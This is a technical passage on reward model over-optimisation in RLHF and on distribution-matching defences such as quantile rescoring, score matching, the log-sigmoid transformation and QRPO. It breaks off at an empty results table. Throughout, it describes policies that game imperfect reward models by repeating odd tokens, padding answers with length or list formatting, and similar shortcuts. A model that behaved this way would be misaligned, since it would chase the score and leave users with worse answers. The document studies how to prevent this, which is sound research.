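# Distribution matching as a defence against reward model over-optimisation

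## Reward models, over-optimisation and the distribution of scores

Developers commonly train a language model to write answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. At first the answers improve along with the scores, but past some point the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This failure is called reward model over-optimisation. Distribution matching is a name for several proposed defences that do not treat a higher score as always better. Some re-express scores relative to a reference distribution, and others train the model to produce answers whose scores match those of human answers.

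### How the training works

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a pretrained language model. Developers fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are example answers usually written by people. One can treat the resulting model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. It also becomes the reference policy, the fixed starting point for measuring change in later steps.

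Next come the comparisons. The reference policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual statistical account of these labels, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

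1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

Two answers of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead in quality raises the better answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. The reward model is a network that estimates this hidden quality. Developers often build it by taking the fine-tuned language model and adding a layer that outputs a single number, the answer's score. They then adjust the model's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

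This calculation uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predicted labels, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to that prompt.

In the last step, developers train the policy to raise its scores. If they maximised the score alone, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy might exploit errors in the reward model, so the objective usually includes a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the quantity to maximise is

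expected score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers that the trained policy writes. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows stronger optimisation. In practice, the score arrives once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty accumulates with each token (a word or a piece of one). The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly samples answers and shifts the policy in small steps towards those that did well.

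Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a KL penalty (beta = 0), the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or divides it among several if they tie. This collapse would occur even with a flawless reward model, so it is separate from over-optimisation, although the KL penalty addresses both.

With a positive beta the objective has an exact optimum:

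π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words: take each answer's reference probability, multiply it by exp(score/beta), and divide by whatever constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Solving the formula for the score gives r = β log(π⋆/π₀) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and for any single prompt the terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

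β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π⋆.

At the optimum, the ratio π⋆/π₀, the factor by which an answer is up-weighted, depends only on the answer's score. Two answers with equal scores therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. The effect of a score difference is exponential: a one-point lead over another answer multiplies the relative odds by about 2.7 at beta = 1 and by about 22,000 at beta = 0.1. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever it scores. PPO and similar algorithms approximate this optimum, and much of the theory of distribution matching starts from it.

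### Measuring over-optimisation

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the general idea to Goodhart's law, which is older than language models. Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase. Lambert also separates over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, on the same measure. An over-optimised policy earns high scores even on new prompts, but the score is not quite the right measure.

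Measuring over-optimisation takes many quality judgements, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on about 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score. The experiment defines true quality as the gold score, so quality can be measured exactly, but this leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people want.

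They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; its KL distance from that policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Under both methods the average gold score rose with KL distance, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

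- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but that beta is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not from theory, and the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000.

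One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times that of "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

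Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later modelled how the achievable gain depends on the KL distance and the amount of data. In this model, true quality is normally distributed, and the gain grows at most like the square root of either the KL distance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Moving further from the reference policy than the data can support therefore brings no further gain. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely fit the predicted dependence on data, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about as well. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

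### What the KL penalty does and does not do

In their 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, which seems the obvious remedy for over-optimisation, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance, so it worked like stopping the training early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, but the 2022 claim is at least supported by a measured curve.

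A stronger penalty can also reduce quality. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies using reward models that compare two answers in words instead of giving each a numerical score. When they lowered beta, which sets the strength of the penalty, from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating from their gold judge rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale used in chess. The rise was not perfectly steady, and they do not claim that even smaller values would help. The gold judge may also be unreliable, since in one of their highly rated runs, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint opened with the same line.

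*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that distance from the reference policy is a crude constraint because the region within a given KL distance is not the region in which the reward model is reliable. In its experiments, the penalty kept the gold score rising only close to the starting policy, while a method that modelled the reliable region directly could go further. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more basic objection that, if the score is wrong, a policy under a KL limit still maximises the wrong score, only over a smaller set of policies. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs omit the penalty altogether. One response to the objection is to change the score instead of the KL limit.

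### Repeated rounds of training

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the trained policy's own answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that, if the coefficients stay constant and distances add up across rounds, splitting a given total distance d into k rounds would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. Each further round therefore adds less than the one before.

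In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) took a 410-million-parameter policy through four rounds of RLHF, using proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. This did not happen in the fourth round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but improvements began to level off after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

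Results depended heavily on what was carried over from one round to the next. The most robust method pooled all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model each round. Continuing from the latest policy did badly, because a policy that had over-optimised once rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. The diminishing returns agree with the 2022 formula but hardly confirm it, because the formula does not describe a process that restarts the policy each round.

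### Two ways a score can mislead

Errors in a proxy score don't always make quality fall as the score rises. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score, which is one half if quality and noise have equal variance. The score overstates the improvement, but expected quality still improves. A decline requires a different kind of error, and two kinds behave differently enough that they should be considered separately.

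One is the rare answer with an absurdly high score. Lambert mentions policies that repeat uncommon tokens because an accident of the reward model's training raises the score. Suppose the reference policy writes such a string once in a million answers, and the reward model scores it ten points above all other answers, which score the same. Under the exact optimum given above, the string makes up about 2% of the trained policy's answers at beta = 1 and 99.8% at beta = 0.5. Errors that produce such scores often enough to matter are called heavy-tailed.

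A reward model can also systematically prefer the wrong feature. The standard example is length. If longer answers in the comparison data were usually better, the model can learn to give length a bonus everywhere, including where further length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues report that they saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are long and that each of these gets an undeserved half-point. The share of long answers grows to 62% at beta = 1, 73% at beta = 0.5 and 99% at beta = 0.1. Someone checking the list of scores for suspicious values would find none, because no single score is unusual.

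Ordinary accuracy tests do not reliably detect either kind. Raychev and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of one reward model. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test set trained a better policy, by gold rating, than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. The test set contains human-written stories, but training depends on how the reward model scores what the policy has learned to write.

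### The distribution of scores

Because average scores hide much of this, Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores. They put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and measured how far the two distributions differed. In every round, the difference shrank early in training and then grew again at high KL distance, and part of this did not show up in the averages.

To get the distribution of scores for a prompt, one draws many answers from a policy, scores each of them, and keeps only the numbers. Nothing guarantees it a tidy shape. When Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, all four distributions leaned the same way, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Suppose, on a much smaller scale, that ten answers from the reference policy to one prompt have these scores:

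0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 9.5

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the share of answers at or below each score. Three of the ten answers score 0.5 or less, so the CDF at 0.5 is 0.3. It is 0.6 at 1.4, 0.9 at 2.3, and 1 at 9.5. Conversely, a quantile gives the score for a given share. The 0.9 quantile is the lowest score with at least 90% of the answers at or below it, which is 2.3. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is 1.1.

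The last answer in the list is suspicious. Its score of 9.5 raises the mean to 2.0, which is higher than seven of the ten scores. If the reward model had given it 95 instead, the mean would have been 10.55, but the CDF values of all ten answers would have stayed the same, because the last answer's was already 1, the maximum.

Ordinary training with a KL penalty shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards. At the exact optimum, the share of answers at each score is the reference policy's share multiplied by exp(score/beta)/Z, where beta is the weight of the penalty and Z is a normalising constant. This factor keeps growing with the score, so there is always an incentive to score higher. One could instead choose a target distribution in advance, using the scores of either the reference policy or human answers, and then judge each score by its percentile in that distribution or train the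 policy to reproduce the distribution. The question is whether the incentive to exploit the reward model disappears if training fixes the distribution of scores in this way.

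## Three procedures called distribution matching

Distribution matching can refer to at least three procedures. Rescoring changes the scores used in training, then maximises the new scores as before. Score matching trains the policy until the reward model's scores for its answers follow a chosen distribution. Text-level matching trains the policy towards a target distribution over whole answers. Whether an incentive to exploit the reward model remains depends on which procedure a developer uses.

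### Rescoring

Rescoring needs a source distribution, which is usually the scores of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. An answer's quantile score is the share of these scores that are no higher than its own. If an answer scores 3.1, and 90 of 100 reference answers score less while 10 score more, its quantile score is 0.90. Some methods train directly on the quantile scores, including *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) and one version of *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

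One can also convert the quantile into a score from a target distribution. Suppose the target is the scores of 100 demonstrations. Sort them, take the 90th from the bottom, and use that number in place of 3.1. If it is 4.2, training treats the answer as though the reward model had given it 4.2. With F for the CDF of the source and G for the CDF of the target, the conversion is

T(r) = G⁻¹(F(r)).

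*Transport away your problems* (2021), a paper on correcting computer simulations, calls this quantile matching and describes it as the one-dimensional case of optimal transport, the way of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The conversion works because answers drawn from a continuous source distribution have quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, 30% of the answers have quantiles below 0.3. Replacing each quantile with the target distribution's value at that quantile therefore gives numbers that follow the target exactly.

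In practice both distributions are lists. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a finite bank of reference answers gives a discrete distribution, so the estimated CDF rises in steps. With 100 reference answers, only 101 quantile scores are possible. Answers scoring 3.1 and 3.2 tie if no reference score lies between them, and every answer that scores above all 100 gets a quantile score of 1, whether the reward model gave it 6 or 60.

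Demonstrations are scarcer than reference answers because a person has to write each one, and datasets often have only one per prompt. Pooling demonstration scores from many prompts would give a longer list, but it would be a questionable target because scores for different prompts are not comparable.

### Changing the policy

Score matching leaves the reward model's scale unchanged and trains the policy to match the target. It is unrelated to the technique of the same name for training diffusion models. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) set the reward for an answer to minus the squared difference between its score and the score of the demonstration for that prompt. If the demonstration scores 4, answers scoring 3.5 and 4.5 both receive a reward of −0.25, and an answer scoring 9.5 receives −30.25.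 An answer can therefore lose reward by scoring too high, which never happens under rescoring.

The most familiar example of text-level matching is the fine-tuning on demonstrations at the start of RLHF. It trains the policy to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, which moves the policy's distribution towards that of the people who wrote them.

The target can also come from a reward model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that the usual KL penalty can lead a policy to nearly ignore minority preferences, and proposes that the policy should reproduce the preferences that the reward model predicts. If the model predicts that 70% of labellers would choose answer A over answer B, the policy should produce A and B in the ratio 7 to 3. The method does this by adding a term based on the negative logarithm of the policy's probability for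 the answer. When that term has a weight of one, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score). This is the optimum of ordinary KL-regularised training at beta = 1 with a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability.

Ordinary RLHF is a form of text-level matching, because maximising its objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from its exact optimum. Text-level matching alone therefore does not protect against over-optimisation. If the target is built from faulty scores, a policy that perfectly matches it will reproduce the faults.

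A policy that reproduces a distribution over answers also reproduces the distribution of their scores. The converse is not true, because very different answers can have the same score.

### Relabelling and changed behaviour

Rescoring and score matching can both produce a histogram of scores that closely matches the target. With score matching, this means that the policy now produces answers with different scores, but with rescoring, what the match means depends on the source distribution.

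Suppose the source is the policy's own current batch, recomputed at each training step. The batch has five answers, and the target is five demonstration scores, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Early in training the reward model scores the answers 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, and the conversion turns these into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Late in training the policy writes five strings of repeated words, which the reward model scores 7.0, 7.2, 8.1, 8.8 and 9.5. These also become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The conversion would relabel any five different scores to fit the target perfectly, so a developer learns nothing from the fit about what the policy writes. The policy also still has an incentive to exploit the reward model, because the string with the highest raw score gets the 5 and training makes strings like it more likely.

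Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a conversion of this kind in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, with a standard normal distribution as the target. Their rewards come from programs that check answers, not from a reward model, and they aim to put different tasks on a common scale. They modify group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They rank the N rewards in a group and apply the inverse normal CDF to (rank − ½)/N. Subtracting ½ keeps the top answer's quantile below 1, where the inverse normal CDF is infinite.

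They prove that for continuous rewards the ideal version of this conversion gives a standard normal distribution, whatever the original distribution was. That suits their purpose, but it means the converted distribution can't be used to check for over-optimisation. Ties are an exception, because tied answers share the average of their converted values. If two of eight answers are right and six are wrong, the right ones get about 1.21 and the wrong ones −0.40, so the converted distribution has only two values and isn't normal.

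If the source distribution is fixed as the reference policy's scores, the converted scores match the target at the start of training, when the policy is still the reference policy, but training then moves them away from it. The reference policy's quantile scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a developer maximises the quantile score with a KL penalty of weight beta, the exact optimum multiplies the density at quantile u by a factor proportional to exp(u/beta). The average quantile score rises from 0.5 to 0.58 at beta = 1 and to 0.90 at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's answers score above the reference policy's 90th percentile. Converted to demonstration scores, these would all fall in the top tenth. Matrenok and colleagues plot the same upward shift for raw scores, assuming that the reference policy's scores are normally distributed.

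With a fixed source, the converted scores change when the policy changes, but they may not stay on target. The simplest way to check a claimed match is to look at the raw scores. If the raw scores keep rising while the converted scores stay on target, the match comes from relabelling.

### Order and gaps

Rescoring answers with a strictly increasing function cannot change which of two answers to a prompt ranks higher, because such a function always gives a higher output for a higher input. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so it picks the same answer before and after rescoring. In the riddle that Gao and colleagues used, a sentence about a tornado outscored "A sponge" on the proxy reward model, and it would still do so after any such rescoring.

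Quantile scores preserve little about the raw scores beyond their ranking. Balashankar and colleagues prove that applying any strictly increasing function to the raw scores does not change the quantile scores computed from them. (They count a tie as half a win, so their quantity differs slightly from the quantile score when scores coincide.) On ranking, they state only that an answer with a higher raw score never gets a lower quantile score, though it may get an equal one. Such ties are common near the top when the list of reference scores is finite. If best-of-n sampling used estimated quantile scores, it might have to choose at random between answers whose raw scores differ.

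KL-regularised training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, because its exact optimum multiplies the relative odds of two answers by exp(gap/beta). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, states this as a proposition and concludes that if two images start out equally likely and the worse one scores higher, the trained model produces the worse one more often. Rescoring with a strictly increasing function can shrink that advantage but can't reverse it.

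Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, so rescoring differs from changing beta only if it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Quantile scores change them a lot. In the earlier list of ten reference scores, the gap between the top two, 2.3 and 9.5, is 24 times the gap between 0.2 and 0.5. The top two have quantile scores of 0.9 and 1, while 0.2 and 0.5 have quantile scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so the gap at the top becomes half the gap at the bottom.

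### Whitening, clipping and the log-sigmoid transformation

Developers already adjust scores in several simpler ways, none of which fixes the whole distribution. The table applies three of these and two rank-based conversions to four of the ten scores. The normal conversion uses the formula of Chen and colleagues.

| Raw score | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
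| Rank converted to a normal distribution | −1.64 | −0.13 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| Whitened | −0.70 | −0.35 | 0.12 | 2.91 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference score 2.3 | −2.22 | −1.46 | −0.69 | 0.00 |

Whitening subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. GRPO does this within each group of answers. The result always has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but the distribution keeps its shape, including the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. *Transport away your problems* shows that quantile matching reduces to a shift and rescaling of this kind when the source and target are both normal. The two methods differ when the distribution is lopsided. If the top score in the list were 95, the other nine whitened scores would all lie between −0.37 and −0.29, so those answers would be hard to distinguish in training, whereas the rank conversions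 would not change. Chen and colleagues calculate that one outlier in a group of 256 can reach 15.97 after whitening, but at most 2.89 under their conversion.

Clipping replaces every score above a limit with the limit itself, so all answers that score above it tie. It is a reasonable guard against absurd scores if the developer knows where scores become absurd, which may vary from prompt to prompt.

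The log-sigmoid transformation has a more careful justification. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call an answer good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). They want the trained policy to write answers as the reference policy would if it kept only the good ones, which means multiplying each answer's reference probability by its probability of being good. KL-regularised training at beta = 1 multiplies it by exp(score), so the score to use is

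log σ(r − r_ref).

Other values of beta make the preference for good answers stronger or weaker. Well below the reference score, the transformed score rises almost as fast as the raw score, and above it the curve flattens towards zero. If labellers would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores at beta = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, although a person might hardly notice the difference between them. With the transformed scores, the factor is about 1.01. Because the transformed score cannot exceed zero, training at beta = 1 can multiply an answer's odds relative to the reference answer by at most 2, but at beta = 0.1 the limit is 1,024.

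For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference score at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for each prompt. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then estimated the percentile from these predictions, assuming a normal distribution. For harmlessness, they used the scores of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". The method therefore uses at most one point from the reference distribution. If two prompts have score distributions with the same 85th percentile but different shapes, the distributions still differ after the transformation.

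They then trained policies for helpfulness and for harmlessness with many KL penalties. At every KL distance, policies trained on transformed scores beat the starting policy more often than those trained on raw scores. This held whether a larger reward model or a separate language model judged the wins. The larger reward model learned from the same comparisons as the one used in training, so it may share some of its errors, and the language model's judgements are probably the better evidence. Gao and colleagues had found that adjusting the KL penalty gave no such gain at a given KL distance. At similar KL distances, policies trained on transformed scores also received fewer very high and very low raw scores, and they relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

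Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid gave the same results as raw scores, as expected, since this shift doesn't change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than raw scores, because zero may be far too high for some prompts and far too low for others.

The log-sigmoid transformation is strictly increasing, so with a single reward model it cannot change which answer best-of-n sampling selects. It can change the selection when scores are added together. Wang and colleagues report that it improves best-of-n results when they add a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score, drawing up to 191 answers at a time. Suppose labellers would prefer one answer to the reference answer 90% of the time on each measure, and a second answer 45% of the time on one measure and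 99% on the other. The sums of their raw scores, measured relative to the reference answers, are equal. After the transformation, each sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both measures, if the two judgements are independent. That probability is 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second, so the more balanced answer now ranks first.

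## Scoring answers by their rank among a reference model's answers

Unlike the log-sigmoid transformation, quantile scores use the whole reference distribution. Matrenok and colleagues train on these scores in their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). Their main aim was to train on individually scored answers with little compute, rather than to prevent over-optimisation. Quantile scores remove the mathematical obstacle to this kind of training.

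### An unknown constant

PPO has to generate fresh answers throughout training, which is expensive. Cheaper methods can use a fixed dataset and fit the policy directly to the exact optimum of KL-regularised training. Taking logarithms of that optimum gives, for every answer,

β · log(π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x).

If a developer knew Z(x), the right-hand side would give a target for each answer, and training would be an ordinary regression. But Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference policy might write, and rare high scores can dominate that average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if reference scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take about e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 3 × 10⁴³) samples per prompt.

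Other methods cancel the constant Z(x) by subtracting the equation for one answer from the equation for another answer to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then fits the policy to labels marking the better answer in each pair, and REBEL fits it to the difference between the two answers' scores. However, a pair shows only which answer is better, or by how much, so training may make one of the answers less likely even if both are better than what the policy currently writes.

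### How QRPO works

QRPO keeps the regression on single answers and changes the score so that the constant is the same, known number for every prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each prompt in the dataset, sample n answers from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Score the training answer, and find the share u of the n reference scores that are no higher. This is its quantile score.
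3. Subtract β · log Z from u, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the squared difference between this result and β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), then repeat for other answers.

The training answers need not come from the policy itself. People, a stronger model or the reference policy could have written them.

The ten reference scores from earlier (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3 and 9.5) can illustrate the targets. At β = 0.1, β · log Z is about 0.77. A training answer that scores 2.1 has a quantile score of 0.8, just above this threshold, so its target probability is 1.35 times its reference probability. An answer that scores 1.2 has a quantile score of 0.5, and its target is about a fifteenth of its reference probability. An answer that scores 12 is higher than all ten, so its target is ten times its reference probability, the same as for an answer that scores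 1,200.

The formula for Z follows from two observations. Z(x) depends on the answers only through their scores, because all answers with the same score contribute the same exponential. And the quantile scores of reference answers are, as before, uniform between 0 and 1 if ties are negligible. The average of exp(u/β) over a uniform distribution is

∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This works poorly when many answers have the same score. Suppose the reference policy solves a maths problem 2% of the time, and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers then get a quantile score of 0.98, because 98% of reference answers score no higher, and right answers get 1. At beta = 0.1, this gap of 0.02 would raise the share of right answers only from 2% to about 2.4%. Balashankar and colleagues, who count a tie as half a win, would give these answers 0.49 and 0.99, and the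 same beta would raise the share to about 75%. When only a few scores are possible, Matrenok and colleagues estimate Z directly from the reference scores, which corrects Z but doesn't widen the 0.02 gap.

### What the trained distribution looks like

At the exact optimum, the density at quantile u is proportional to exp(u/β). Dividing by Z gives the density itself:

exp(u/β) / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

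The reward model does not appear in this formula. One that assigned scores at random would give the same density, so the density does not measure true quality, which can fall while the average quantile score rises. Balashankar and colleagues prove more generally that, for any function applied to the quantile scores, the KL divergence and the win rate against the reference policy do not depend on the reward model or the reference policy. This win rate is based on the training reward model's scores.

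The table compares the optimum at beta = 0.1 with two other ways of favouring high-scoring answers. All figures are calculations that assume no ties and exact quantiles.

| | Mean quantile | KL divergence (nats) | Largest up-weighting factor | Share of answers above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on quantile scores, beta = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 10 | 63% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 10 | 65% |
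| Uniform sampling from the top tenth | 0.95 | 2.30 | 10 | 100% |

None of the three makes any answer more than about ten times as likely as before, so none can multiply the expected harm from bad answers by more than about ten. Sampling only from the top tenth raises the mean quantile the most under that limit, but it has the largest KL divergence because it never produces the other 90% of answers.

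Training on quantile scores and best-of-10 sampling are much closer to each other. If the score is the logarithm of the quantile, the optimum is exactly best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1, which is best-of-11 at β = 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues therefore describe QRPO's optimum as an approximation to best-of-n. In preliminary experiments, they found the logarithm worked slightly worse than the quantile itself.

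For small β, the mean quantile is close to 1 − β, the KL divergence is close to log(1/β) − 1, and the largest up-weighting factor is close to 1/β, or about 100 at β = 0.01. These figures are the same for every prompt, which makes β easier to interpret than it is with raw scores. If raw reference scores are normally distributed, training on them at β = 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 50 nats when their standard deviation is 1, but half a nat when it is 0.1.

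The limit on up-weighting depends on which scores replace the quantiles. QRPO allows them to be converted to normally distributed scores, for instance. For a standard normal, the normalising constant is exp(1/(2β²)), or e⁵⁰ at β = 0.1. The up-weighting factor then has no maximum, because the converted score grows without limit as the quantile approaches 1.

The limit also applies only to one round of training. Matrenok and colleagues note that quantile scores become less informative when the policy improves far beyond the reference policy, and they suggest training in several rounds, with each trained policy becoming the next reference. They show that N rounds at a given β have the same optimum as one round at β/N, but their proof keeps the score fixed. If a developer recalculates the quantiles against each new reference policy, the limits multiply. Two rounds at β = 0.1 can then make an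 answer 100 times as likely, whereas one round at β = 0.05 can make it at most about 20 times as likely.

### When training lowers the probability of good answers

QRPO raises the probability of a training answer only if the answer beats a large enough share of reference answers, given by β · log Z. This threshold is 77% at β = 0.1, about 95% at β = 0.01 and 99% at β = 0.001. If the training answers come from the reference policy, most of them therefore become less likely. Matrenok and colleagues observed this at every β they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

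Another training dataset contained preferred and rejected answers, with average quantile scores of about 0.91 and 0.45 respectively. At beta = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At beta = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the dataset, and the regression does not control which ones.

This can still improve the policy, because lowering the probability of bad answers more than that of good ones may raise the probability of better answers that aren't in the dataset. They say this happens at beta = 0.0003, which gave their best chat results. But at small values of beta they also saw models improve quickly and then get much worse, and they advise against small values for models that must handle many kinds of task. At beta = 0.0003, the exact optimum could make an answer about 3,300 times as likely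 as it is under the reference model, so the formula offers much less protection than at 0.1.

### How many reference answers are enough?

With a finite sample, the quantile score is an estimate. Matrenok and colleagues give its standard deviation as √(u(1 − u)/n), which is about 0.067 for an answer at the 90th percentile (u = 0.9) with 20 reference answers (n = 20). The regression divides this error by beta. An error of 0.067 changes the target up-weighting by a factor of about two at beta = 0.1 and about 800 at beta = 0.01.

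Balashankar and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the quantile scores of all answers to a prompt are simultaneously accurate to within √(log(2/δ)/(2K)), where K is the number of reference answers. They use K = 100, so with 95% probability all the errors are below about 0.14. Halving the bound takes four times as many reference answers.

QRPO improved steadily as Matrenok and colleagues increased the number of reference answers when the training answers came from the reference policy, but one to three reference answers per prompt were almost as good as more when the training answers came from a stronger model. Most of the stronger model's answers would outscore nearly every reference answer, so sampling more of them adds little information.

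Their main chat results used only one reference answer per prompt on one dataset and three on the other. With one reference answer, the quantile score is 1 if the training answer scores at least as high as that answer and 0 otherwise. The training scores were so coarse that these results provide little evidence about the benefits of an accurate quantile map.

### Results on chat and code

For the chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on the Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback datasets. They took all scores from the reward model ArmoRM. They compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a preference method that adjusts for answer length. Each method had the same budget of 225 trained models, and they selected the best settings on separate validation prompts.

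The table gives length-controlled win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
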